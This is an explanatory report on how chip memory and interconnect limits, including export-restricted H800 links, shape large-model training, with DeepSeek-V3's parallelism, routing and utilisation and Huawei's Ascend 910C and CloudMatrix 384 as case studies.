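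Small clusters and slow links therefore both push a compute-constrained actor away from tensor parallelism. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with 16 pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism across eight servers, but without tensor parallelism. Each weight matrix then has to fit on a single chip, which DeepSeek says was possible only after careful work to reduce training's memory use.

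## How does memory limit model size and training speed?

During training, a chip's HBM holds the weights, the gradients and the running averages kept by the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), which all grow with the size of the model, as well as activations, which grow with the amount of text the chip processes at once.

### Bytes per weight

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, gave the standard sum. Chips multiply with 16-bit numbers because that is faster, but many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number, so the optimiser works on a separate 32-bit copy. With Adam, each weight takes up:

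- 2 bytes for the 16-bit copy that the chip multiplies with
- 2 bytes for the gradient
- 4 bytes for the optimiser's 32-bit copy
- 8 bytes for the two running averages

Mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer takes 16 bytes of memory per weight. OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, occupies 3 GB as a trained 16-bit model but needs at least 24 GB during training. Software can discard the gradients and the 16-bit copy of the weights between steps, but it must keep the other 12 bytes per weight throughout the run.

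At 12 bytes per weight, Meta's dense Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights needs 4.9 TB, or at least 61 chips with 80 GB of memory each. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 671 billion weights, needs 8.1 TB, or at least 101 of the same chips. These minimums, also shown in the table, don't include memory for activations.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | 405 billion, 12 bytes | 405 billion, 16 bytes | 671 billion, 12 bytes | 671 billion, 16 bytes |
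|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H800 | 80 | 61 | 81 | 101 | 135 |
| H20 | 96 | 51 | 68 | 84 | 112 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 | 38 | 51 | 63 | 84 |
| H200 | 141 | 35 | 46 | 58 | 77 |
| Rubin | 288 | 17 | 23 | 28 | 38 |

Clusters that can train such models in a reasonable time have far more memory than this. A developer would need about 3,250 H100s to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. Together they have 260 TB of memory, 40 times what the 405-billion-weight model needs at 16 bytes per weight.

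An H100 has 80 GB of memory. At 16 bytes per weight, it can hold the training state of 5 billion weights, and a server of eight can hold 40 billion. Any larger model has to be split across servers, however slow the links between them are. This is a problem for a developer with H800s, which have the same 80 GB of memory but slowed links to carry the resulting traffic.

MoE models reach the memory limit earlier than dense models. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the 405-billion-weight dense model. V3 needs 1.7 times the memory for about a tenth of the arithmetic, or about 16 times as much memory per FLOP. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) adds that memory use is less predictable, since it jumps when the router sends too many tokens to one expert.

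### Stored activations

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up what one transformer layer has to keep for the backward pass:

bytes per layer = s × n × d_model × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ d_model)

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, n is the number of sequences in a microbatch, and a is the number of attention heads, the separate comparisons each layer makes between tokens. The 34 covers the inputs to the layer's operations. The other term covers the scores for every pair of tokens, so it grows quickly with longer sequences.

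GPT-3 has 96 attention heads, so a single sequence of 2,048 tokens produces 2.9 GB of activations per layer, or 275 GB across all 96 layers.

Tensor parallelism can divide the memory for stored activations among the chips that share a layer, but pipeline parallelism does not help. With eight stages, each stage has an eighth of the layers, but the first stage has to start about eight microbatches before the first one returns for its backward pass. It therefore stores activations for about eight microbatches at once, which take about as much memory as one microbatch's activations for all the layers.

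If 64 chips share one copy of GPT-3, with eight-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages, each chip holds 44 GB of weights, gradients and optimiser state plus 34 GB of activations. That total of 78 GB leaves 2 GB of working space on an 80 GB card. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that a run can crash with over 30% of its memory unused because the free memory is too scattered.

### Memory bandwidth and small microbatches

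Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that an H100 can do about 299 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. The 295 FLOP per byte given earlier for 16-bit numbers is equivalent to 295 MACs per number moved, almost the same ratio, because each 16-bit number takes two bytes and each MAC counts as two FLOP.

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × K × N MACs and moves MK + KN + MN numbers. For n × n matrices, that is n³ MACs for 3n² numbers, or n ÷ 3 MACs per number, which reaches 299 when n is about 900. With smaller square matrices, the H100's arithmetic units have to wait for memory.

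The weight matrices of large models are much bigger than 900 on both sides. The number of tokens is the side that becomes too short, often because a pipeline splits the batch into microbatches. For each microbatch, the chip rereads its weights and adds the new gradients to a running total in memory. Halving the microbatch halves the arithmetic but leaves this memory traffic unchanged.

Updating the running total is the tightest constraint, because the chip has to read and write one number per weight for every microbatch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 needs about 591 tokens per microbatch for its memory to keep up with its arithmetic. With 64 tokens, it would run at about a tenth of its peak speed. The same calculation gives about 470 tokens for the Ascend 910C and 74 for the H20, which needs fewer because its arithmetic is slow relative to its memory bandwidth.

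Dense models usually exceed this threshold. Falcon-180B's microbatches would have had 2,048 tokens each in the arrangement described earlier. But a 64-stage pipeline with a zero-bubble schedule needs at least 127 microbatches, which would have left about 516 tokens in each.

MoE models fall below the threshold more easily because each expert processes only part of a microbatch. If a model has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, the average expert processes only 64 tokens from a microbatch of 2,048. Reaching 591 tokens per expert would take a microbatch of about 19,000 tokens, pooled from all the chips that share the experts.

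Larger microbatches need more memory. In the GPT-3 example, each extra sequence per microbatch adds 34 GB of activations to a chip that has 2 GB to spare. A developer can instead keep the microbatches large and split the weight matrices across chips (tensor parallelism). In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, this is the better choice when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. But slow links hurt tensor parallelism more than other methods.

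A developer with a very large cluster can also split the model so finely that each chip's weights fit in the small, fast memory on the processor itself, and the chip no longer has to reload them from HBM. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that H100 servers could do this only if the links between them ran at close to NVLink speed. This rules out the option for most compute-constrained actors.

The usual remedies for a shortage of memory capacity are to split the training state across accelerators, recompute activations, move data to the server's main memory, or store numbers at lower precision, but each has a drawback.

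### Sharing out the optimiser state

Ordinary data parallelism wastes memory because every copy of the model keeps the same gradients and optimiser state. ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), a method by Rajbhandari and colleagues, divides this data among the copies.

Sharding the optimiser state across chips uses the two stages of the all-reduce that data parallelism already needs. After the reduce-scatter, each chip holds the finished gradients for one slice of the weights. It updates that slice and stores optimiser state only for it. The all-gather then distributes the updated weights instead of the gradients, so the traffic stays the same.

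For a model of 7.5 billion weights on 64 chips, the memory per chip falls as follows:

| What the copies share out | Memory per chip (GB) | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | none |
| Optimiser state | 31.4 | none |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 16.6 | none |
| Optimiser state, gradients and weights | 1.9 | 50% |

The last row is ZeRO-3, which Narayanan and colleagues tested in the experiment described earlier. Chips collect each layer's weights before the forward pass and again before the backward pass, so they receive three numbers per weight instead of the two that ordinary data parallelism needs. The extra exchange happens during the forward pass, when the links would otherwise be idle, so the break-even number of tokens per chip does not change.

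Common software collects the weights again for every microbatch, which adds communication. The break-even figure, about 20,000 tokens for an H100 with a 50 GB/s network card, then applies to each microbatch rather than the whole step.

This is especially wasteful for MoE models, since the chips collect experts that few tokens use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the Allen Institute for AI, where training slowed as the team added experts, even though the useful arithmetic per token barely changed. The team switched to software that leaves the weights in place and sends tokens to them, and used it to train models of up to 1.2 trillion weights on 512 Nvidia B300 chips.

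In tests on 64 to 400 GPUs, Rajbhandari and colleagues found that doubling the number of chips more than doubled the speed, whereas speeds stalled in Narayanan and colleagues' experiment. The results differ because Rajbhandari and colleagues used the freed memory to give each chip more data, while Narayanan and colleagues kept the total batch fixed. A developer can keep giving each chip more data only until the total batch reaches its critical size.

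### Recomputing activations

A chip can also discard most activations and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Full recomputation stores only the input of each layer. The forward pass is about a third of a step's arithmetic, so repeating it should add about a third to the time. Korthikanti and colleagues measured an increase of 30-40%.

They proposed recomputing only the attention scores, which take up a lot of memory but little arithmetic. For the 64-chip GPT-3 example, the options compare as follows:

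| Method | Activations per chip (GB) | Total per chip (GB) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 34 | 78 | none |
| Recompute attention scores | 10 | 54 | about 2.7% more FLOP |
| Recompute every layer | under 1 | about 44 | 30-40% more time |

Training a model with 530 billion weights on 2,240 A100s reached 54.2% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed with Korthikanti and colleagues' methods, compared with 42.1% with full recomputation.

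Later runs made similar trade-offs. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean MoE model whose developers rejected full recomputation because it slowed training by "several tens of percent". They recomputed only the parts that used the most memory. Falcon's developers chose 40 GB A100s to save money. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that recomputing just the activation functions and normalisation steps halved each block's memory use without slowing training.

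Recomputing activations saves less memory in MoE models. When Tao and colleagues recomputed every block, activation memory fell by nearly two-thirds but peak memory by only about a quarter, and training slowed by about a fifth. Recomputing a block whose experts are on other chips also repeats the exchange of tokens between chips, so it uses link bandwidth as well as extra computation.

### Moving data to host memory

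A server's ordinary memory, or host memory, is larger and cheaper than HBM. It usually connects to the chips over PCIe, which in its fifth generation carries about 64 GB/s each way.

Optimiser state is the easiest data to move off a chip, because the chip needs it only once per step. At 12 bytes per weight, the state for 5 billion weights is 60 GB, which takes about a second to move in each direction. DeepSeek-V3's training steps lasted about 20 seconds, so a transfer of that size could run in the background.

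Activations are much harder to offload. An H100 at half its peak speed would take 1.4 seconds to run the forward pass of one GPT-3 sequence and would produce 275 GB of activations in that time. That is 190 GB/s, three times what the PCIe connection can carry. Tao and colleagues found that B300s produced activations about six times faster than PCIe could move them, and they gave up on offloading them.

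Offloading can greatly increase the maximum model size. According to *Scalable and Efficient MoE Training for Multitask Multilingual Models* (2021), moving gradients and optimiser state to host memory raised the limit on 512 A100s from 400 billion weights to 3.5 trillion. *OOM* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-weight MoE model on four H100s with 320 GB of HBM in total, although the model's state would take up nearly 2 TB at 16 bytes per weight.

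A model that fits in memory can still take too long to train from scratch. Four H100s at 40% utilisation would need 200 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so setups this small are better suited to adapting an existing model.

Host memory can also run out. The test servers in *MLP-Offload* (2025) had 512 GB, enough for the optimiser state of models of up to about 40 billion weights. Larger models had to use disks, which are slower still.

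Nvidia's GH200 connects the main processor to the GPU with a faster link than PCIe, and *SuperOffload* (2025) found in tests that offloading on this chip was faster than keeping everything on the GPU. The main processor updated the weights while the GPU continued with the backward pass, and the freed HBM held activations that the GPU would otherwise have recomputed. On 4 and 16 chips, the method was on average 2.5 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload, an older offloading method. A university group could buy such chips, but a developer under export controls could not count on getting them.

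### HyperOffload

In Huawei's CloudMatrix384, all 384 chips can reach a shared pool of host memory over the Unified Bus. *HyperOffload* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, presents software designed to use this pool without leaving the chips waiting.

Ordinary offloading software chooses what to move while the program runs, often too late. When Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on Ascend 910Cs, such software increased the running time from 5.5 seconds to 15. Part of the delay came from reorganising memory, which took 6.7 seconds.

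HyperOffload plans the transfers before the program starts. The compiler, which turns the model's code into a list of operations, adds explicit steps for fetching data from the pool, storing it there and freeing the chip's memory. For each step it then:

1. lists the positions in the program where the step could go
2. estimates when the transfer would finish and how much arithmetic could overlap with it
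3. picks the position with the lowest combined cost in waiting time and occupied memory

A fetch that starts too late stalls the chip, and one that starts too early fills HBM with data the chip doesn't need yet.

Liu and colleagues tested HyperOffload on a single server of eight 910Cs at several transfer speeds, most of them emulated. It cut the time per training step by 2% to 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3. For LLaMA-8B, the gains were 5.7% to 21.5% at 40-70 GB/s. At 33.6 GB/s, the speed they actually measured, it only matched the baseline.

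Part of the gain came from splitting the model less. The baseline used two-way tensor parallelism and two pipeline stages to fit the models in memory. With offloading, Liu and colleagues could drop both and use data parallelism, plus expert parallelism for DeepSeek-V3, at the same total batch size. The extra memory therefore reduced traffic between chips.

The DeepSeek-V3 result is weak evidence about training the full model. Liu and colleagues must have used a much smaller version, because their baseline ran without offloading on eight chips with about 1 TB of HBM in total, and 671 billion weights need 8 TB even at 12 bytes each. They also did not test across servers.

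### Lower-precision numbers

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they take up. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic after testing the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues report a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25%.

Switching the working copy of the weights to 8 bits saves little memory in training. If the gradients stay at 16 bits and the optimiser's numbers at 32, the total falls from 16 bytes per weight to 15. Most of the benefit comes from using 8-bit numbers elsewhere. Tao and colleagues used an 8-bit format to shrink some of the stored activations and the tokens that chips send to one another, while keeping one 32-bit copy of each weight. For A.X K1, 8-bit arithmetic made training about 10% faster. It does not relax the 591-token threshold, because it doubles both the H100's arithmetic speed and the number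 of values its memory can deliver per second.

Changing the optimiser saves more memory. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, keeps one running average for most weights instead of two, which removes about 4 bytes per weight. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a plan to keep the training state of a model with 129 billion weights in the host memory of a server with eight Nvidia B200s, where about 2.08 TB was available. With every number stored at 32 bits, Adam would need 2.06 TB and Muon about 1.55 TB. Only Muon would leave enough room for a 0.1 TB lookup table that the model also uses.

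## How did DeepSeek-V3 train on chips with restricted links?

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, after about 54 days of pre-training (the main stage, in which a model learns from raw text) on 2,048 H800s. The H800's NVLink carries 400 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. DeepSeek published the run's design and measured speed, so the calculations in the earlier sections can be compared with a real run.

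### The cluster and the split

The cluster had 256 servers with eight GPUs each. Each GPU had its own 50 GB/s InfiniBand card, and Zhao and colleagues describe the eight cards per server as compensation for the slowed NVLink. But an H100 server can use the same cards. The export limit slowed the links inside each server but not the links between servers.

In 58 of V3's 61 layers, one shared expert processes every token, and a router picks eight more from a pool of 256. Each expert's matrices are small, at 7,168 (the model's width) by 2,048 numbers. By the one-sided formula given earlier, only 1.5 H800s could share a matrix of that size without waiting for NVLink, which in practice means one. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because NVLink bandwidth was limited.

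DeepSeek split the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts across 64 GPUs, so one copy of the model needed 1,024 GPUs. The cluster had room for two copies, each training on different data. Each GPU held four experts from every expert layer in its stage. The 58 expert layers contain about 654 billion expert weights, or 0.64 billion per GPU, which take up only 1.3 GB at 16 bits.

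### Sending each token to at most four servers

Expert parallelism moves traffic from NVLink to the slower InfiniBand cards, because most of a token's experts sit in other servers. A GPU has to send each token's 7,168 numbers to its eight experts (the dispatch) and get the results back (the combine). If those experts were in eight different servers, the GPU would have to send the token over its network card up to eight times.

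DeepSeek changed the router to prevent this, a method it calls node-limited routing. As DeepSeek describes it, the router:

1. scores all 256 experts for the token
2. treats the 32 experts in each server as a group and adds up the two highest scores in each group
3. keeps the four servers with the highest totals
4. picks the token's eight experts from those four servers

The GPU then sends one copy of the token over InfiniBand to each chosen server. The receiving GPU forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the experts. At the 160 GB/s it achieves, NVLink can forward 3.2 copies in the time a 50 GB/s InfiniBand card takes to receive one, so DeepSeek calculates that a token could use up to 13 experts with the same communication overhead.

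The cap halves the InfiniBand traffic in the worst case, but the average saving is probably smaller. If the router chose experts at random, a token's eight experts would be spread across about 5.3 servers on average, and a cap of four would remove about a quarter of the traffic.

DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers. It kept the returning results at 16 bits for accuracy, so a round trip took three bytes per number instead of four. With both measures, a token created at most 7,168 × 3 × 4 bytes, or 86 KB, of InfiniBand traffic per expert layer in each pass, which comes to 10 MB over 58 layers and two passes. The cluster processed 273 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 a second per GPU, so each network card carried up to 15 GB/s on average, out of the 40 GB/s that Zhao and colleagues assume is available. If each token had gone to eight servers, with 16-bit numbers both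 ways, the load would have been 41 GB/s, more than the cards could deliver.

These averages make the problem look easier than it was, because the exchanges come in bursts and the next calculation has to wait for them.

The forwarding also took up part of each chip. An H800 has 132 processor blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of them for moving data between InfiniBand and NVLink, adding up returning results and similar work. The matrix units in those blocks sit almost idle. Twenty blocks are 15% of the chip's total, equivalent to about 310 GPUs across the cluster. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers to build separate circuits for these jobs.

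### DualPipe

Even with less traffic, a GPU that alternated between sending data and computing would spend about half its time waiting. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, gives every GPU work to compute while its links are transferring data.

DualPipe feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends. The GPUs that hold the first layers for one stream also hold the last layers for the other, so a GPU usually has one microbatch on its forward pass and another on its backward pass. DeepSeek splits each pass into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine steps, and staggers the two microbatches so that the GPU computes for one while the links carry data for the other. It also postpones computing the weight gradients, as zero-bubble schedules do.

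DeepSeek gives formulas for the idle time per step. Here N is the number of stages, F and B are the times for a forward and a backward pass of one microbatch, W is the part of B spent on weight gradients, and FB is the time for an overlapped pair of passes:

- standard schedule: (N − 1) × (F + B)
- zero-bubble schedule with standard memory: (N − 1) × (F + B − 2W)
- DualPipe: (N/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

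Suppose the forward arithmetic takes one unit of time, each half of the backward arithmetic also takes one, and communication adds 1.5 units to each pass. Communication then takes as long as computation, as it roughly did for V3. The forward pass (F) takes 2.5 units and the backward pass (B) takes 3.5, including 1 for the weight gradients (W). If communication overlaps perfectly with computation, a combined forward and backward pass (FB) takes 3 units. With 16 stages, the idle time is 90 units for the standard schedule, 60 for the zero-bubble schedule and 24.5 for DualPipe. Most of DualPipe's advantage depends on heavy communication. With no communication, the zero-bubble schedule would idle for 15 units and DualPipe for 14.

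This method uses more memory because each GPU has to hold weights for two stages and slightly more activations. The increase was manageable for V3 because its experts were already spread over so many GPUs. A dense model on the same chips would need far more memory for the second set of weights.

Zhao and colleagues timed the steps on the full cluster. In a 19.9-second step, overlapped forward and backward passes took 14.0 seconds, non-overlapped passes took 3.6, the pipeline bubble took 2.1, and the weight update took 0.3.

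### Arithmetic in 8 bits

Working in 8 bits doubles the H800's speed in theory, but 8 bits can represent only a few values. DeepSeek's format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. If a long list of numbers shares one scaling factor, a single very large value makes the small ones round to zero.

DeepSeek gave every 128 activations of a token, and every 128-by-128 block of weights, a separate scaling factor. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a test on random matrices, summing over 4,096 numbers produced errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code moves the running total into 32-bit registers after every 128 products, which barely slows the computation because other threads keep multiplying.

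Only the large matrix multiplications run at 8 bits. Attention's comparisons between tokens, the router and a few other sensitive operations stay at 16 or 32 bits, as do the gradients and the master copy of the weights. DeepSeek stored Adam's two running averages at 16 bits instead of 32, which cuts the state kept between steps from 12 bytes per weight to 8, or from 8.1 TB to 5.4 TB for V3.

In DeepSeek's tests on two smaller models, training loss, which measures a model's prediction error, differed by less than 0.25% between 8-bit and 16-bit runs of about a trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues considered such comparisons too expensive at full scale, so there is no 16-bit V3 to compare with, but the indirect evidence is good. DeepSeek says the V3 run never had to go back to an earlier saved version, and the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmarks of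 the time.

### How busy were the chips?

V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. At about 250 billion FLOP per token, that is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each GPU averaged 386 TFLOP/s. This is 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, and about 20% of its 8-bit peak.

The answer depends partly on how one counts the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues give a higher figure that includes attention comparisons with later tokens, which a language model does not use. A common shortcut, six FLOP per active weight per token, leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a lower total from general scaling formulas.

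| Way of counting | Total FLOP | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention comparisons | 4.1 × 10^24 | 432 | 44% | 22% |
| Only the comparisons the model uses | 3.7 × 10^24 | 386 | 39% | 20% |
| Six FLOP per active weight per token | 3.3 × 10^24 | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| General scaling formulas | 2.9 × 10^24 | 302 | 31% | 15% |

Comparing the run with the 16-bit peak makes it look more efficient than it was, because most of its multiplications used the faster 8-bit mode. But the model could not reach the 8-bit peak, since it does some of its work at higher precision. Zhao and colleagues report the share of the 16-bit peak, as most older papers do.

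The GPU-hour total may also leave out time lost to hardware failures or restarts. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly 2.664 million. The total therefore looks like a steady rate multiplied by the number of tokens.

DeepSeek calculated the well-known cost of $5.6 million by adding 124,000 GPU-hours for later training stages to the same figure and assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It says the total excludes earlier research and test runs.

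### What the slow links cost

Narayanan et al. reached 52% of peak speed and Korthikanti et al. reached 54%, both with dense models on unrestricted A100s. At 54% of peak speed, V3's pre-training would have taken 39 days instead of 54 days, saving about 750,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at DeepSeek's assumed price.

This probably overstates the effect of the export limit. A100s are slower at arithmetic, so their links can keep up more easily, and dense models need no token exchange between servers. A cluster of H100s training the same model would have had the same InfiniBand cards and also needed node-limited routing or something like it. The faster NVLink would have made tensor parallelism an option for DeepSeek and sped up forwarding inside each server.

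The engineering effort is harder to estimate. DeepSeek wrote its own communication code, partly in Nvidia's low-level instruction language, and tuned by hand how many processor blocks each task received. Zhao and colleagues also developed a logarithmic number format that would have compressed the returning results to 8 or 10 bits. It worked in tests on models of about 7 billion weights, but they dropped it because converting the numbers back and forth could add 50-100% overhead to the exchange. A university group with the same chips but fewer specialists might have fallen far short of 39%.

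### Hardware limits in DeepSeek's later reports

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek removed the cap on the number of servers a token can visit and redesigned how it splits the model. New software divides the experts into small waves, so that a GPU computes one wave while the tokens for the next are still arriving. In inference tests (running a finished model), the new software was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without this overlap. DeepSeek checked the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

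DeepSeek also worked out how much bandwidth an expert layer needs. Suppose an expert has three matrices of h by d numbers, where h is the model's width and d the expert's inner width. Processing one token takes 6hd FLOP. Sending the token at 8 bits and returning the result at 16 bits takes 3h bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 2d FLOP per byte transferred, regardless of the model's width. V4-Pro's experts have an inner width of 3,072, which gives 6,144 FLOP per byte. If a chip's peak speed divided by its link speed is below that, data transfer can finish before the arithmetic does. DeepSeek concludes that bandwidth beyond this point brings little, and advises chip makers to aim for this balance rather than keep adding bandwidth.

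At 8-bit precision, an H100 does about 4,400 FLOP for each byte its NVLink can carry one way, which is comfortably below DeepSeek's limit. The H800's link was slowed to meet export rules, which raises the ratio to about 10,000 and puts it above the limit. Nvidia's unrestricted Rubin is also above it, at about 11,700. These comparisons assume that the traffic stays on NVLink. A 50 GB/s network card could keep up with only about 300 TFLOP/s of expert-layer computation.

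By the same formula, wider experts do more arithmetic for each byte received, so a developer can widen them to compensate for slow links. V3's experts have an inner width of 2,048 and a threshold of 4,096 FLOP per byte. V4-Pro's experts are 50% wider, and each token uses six of them instead of eight.

DeepSeek still lists links among the difficulties of training V4. A new kind of connection between layers increased the traffic between pipeline stages, and DeepSeek had to adjust DualPipe to handle it, which lengthened the overlapped passes by 6.7%. DeepSeek also halved the traffic from averaging the experts' gradients by sending them at 16 bits.

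By September 2026, DeepSeek's emphasis had moved to memory. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek names computing, storage and bandwidth as the main obstacle to cheaper use of its models. During this use, called inference, the chip has to keep data about every earlier token of a conversation. DeepSeek cut the part that always stays in HBM to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the previous Flash model's figure.

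### Did the controls fail?

The measurements partly support the view that good software overcame the restriction, letting DeepSeek train a model that competed with the best American ones even though Nvidia had slowed the links. A chip with 44% of the H100's NVLink bandwidth ran at 39% of its peak, which is lower than the best older runs but not drastically lower. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar to this view when they write of "leveling the playing field for smaller teams".

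The total amount of computing still limits a developer, however well it uses its chips. V3's cluster sustained about 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes nearly five months and one of 10^26 FLOP takes four years. DeepSeek's network design allowed 16,384 GPUs, eight times as many as V3 used, which would have finished the larger run in six months. Better communication software could at most raise utilisation from 39% of the 16-bit peak to 100%, making training 2.6 times as fast, or about five times as fast if every operation ran at 8 bits. Zhao and colleagues blame regulation for the smaller cluster, so by their account the controls limited the run, more through the number of chips than through the speed of the links.

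Software can also reduce the arithmetic that a model needs, and this is the better argument for the first view. V3's sparse design helped DeepSeek far more than its communication code did. A dense model with 405 billion weights would have needed about ten times as many FLOP per token and taken about 18 months to train on the same cluster. But developers with more chips can use sparse designs too. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* treats V3 as a favourable choice within the known scaling laws. Its formulas predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all of V3's training.

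DeepSeek may not have trained V4 on chips with restricted links, so V4 may not be further proof that such chips are enough. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* compared traces of the random starting values in published weights with the patterns that different chips produce. V3's traces matched the generation that includes the H800, while V4-Pro's matched Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. The match shows which kind of chip created the starting weights, and makes it likely, though not certain, that the same kind did the training. It does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the rules. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips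 for V3, which used 2,048.

DeepSeek's search for hardware also suggests that software has not solved its compute shortage. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and is adapting its software to Huawei's chips in return for supply. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

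## How well do systems with weaker chips and links train at scale?

The Huawei chips that DeepSeek hopes to train on have slower arithmetic and slightly slower memory than the H800. Huawei compensates by putting two dies in each Ascend 910C package and connecting hundreds of packages on one fast network.

### Two dies in one package

The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, so no ordinary die can be larger than that. Large dies also waste more silicon, because one defect can ruin the whole die. Designers who want more arithmetic units or memory in a package therefore place two or more dies side by side and connect them.

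Each die has its own memory and reaches the other die's memory only over the link between them. If a 910C die needs equal amounts of data from both memories, the half from the other die arrives at 270 GB/s, which limits the total to 540 GB/s, a third of what the die would get from its own memory alone.

Nvidia's Blackwell B200 also joins two dies. Nvidia lists its memory bandwidth as 8 TB/s, or 4 TB/s per die, and the bandwidth of the link between the dies as 10 TB/s. In the table, the 10 TB/s is assumed to count both directions, as Nvidia's NVLink figures do.

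| One-way speed per die (GB/s) | Ascend 910C | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Link to the other die | 270 | 5,000 |
| Scale-up links to other packages | 196 | 450 |

Each die in a B200 can read the other die's memory as fast as its own, so software can treat the package as one large GPU. The Ascend 910C's die-to-die link is only 1.4 times as fast as its links to other packages, so software usually treats the two dies as separate chips, each with its own part of the model. When Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 model on Ascend hardware, for example, they could place one expert on each die.

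This causes little slowdown when the model is large. By the tile formula given earlier, a 910C die needs a tile only about 1,900 numbers wide to avoid waiting for data from its neighbour, and the layers of large dense models are several times wider.

Cluster sizes are hard to compare because some developers count dies and others count packages. *Zeta* (2026) describes a single server as having 16 Ascend 910C accelerators with 64 GB each, which is eight packages. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) puts "128 Ascend 910C NPUs" (neural processing units, Huawei's name for its AI chips) in eight servers, which suggests 64 packages. A reported number of 910Cs can therefore be twice the number a buyer or customs officer would count.

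### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a supernode with 384 AI chip packages. Its 48 servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold only switches. Based on details from Zuo and colleagues, each server has seven switch chips and the switch racks hold another 112, for a total of 448 switch chips to connect the 384 packages. The 5,376 links between the server switches and the rack switches have enough combined capacity for every server to send at full speed at once.

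The nearest American equivalent to the CloudMatrix 384 in 2025 was Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. At 16 bits, the CloudMatrix has a peak speed of 289 PFLOP/s (thousand trillion FLOP per second), compared with 180 for the Nvidia rack. It also has about 3.6 times as much HBM, at 49 TB. Far more of a training run's traffic can therefore stay on fast links. DeepSeek-V3's 64-way expert parallelism, which had to cross eight H800 servers over InfiniBand, would fit inside one CloudMatrix 384.

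*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab changed the way it splits a model, dividing the weights of a 285-billion-weight MoE model among the chips of a supernode. The method works like ZeRO-3 inside each supernode, and only gradient averaging between copies of the model uses the slower links between supernodes.

The weights then fit in memory without a pipeline, so the pipeline's idle time disappears. On 1,024 devices, the step time fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Further software changes cut it to 24.5 seconds on the same hardware, about two-thirds of the original time.

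The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for an NVL72. Huawei's system therefore uses nearly four times the power for 1.6 times the peak speed, or about 2.4 times the energy per FLOP.

To match the arithmetic speed of 72 Nvidia packages, Huawei needs about 240 of its own, each with two dies and eight stacks of memory. Nvidia can connect its 72 GPUs with copper cables because they sit in one rack. Huawei's links run between racks over optical fibre, which requires transceivers, modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 transceivers per supernode, including those for the scale-out network.

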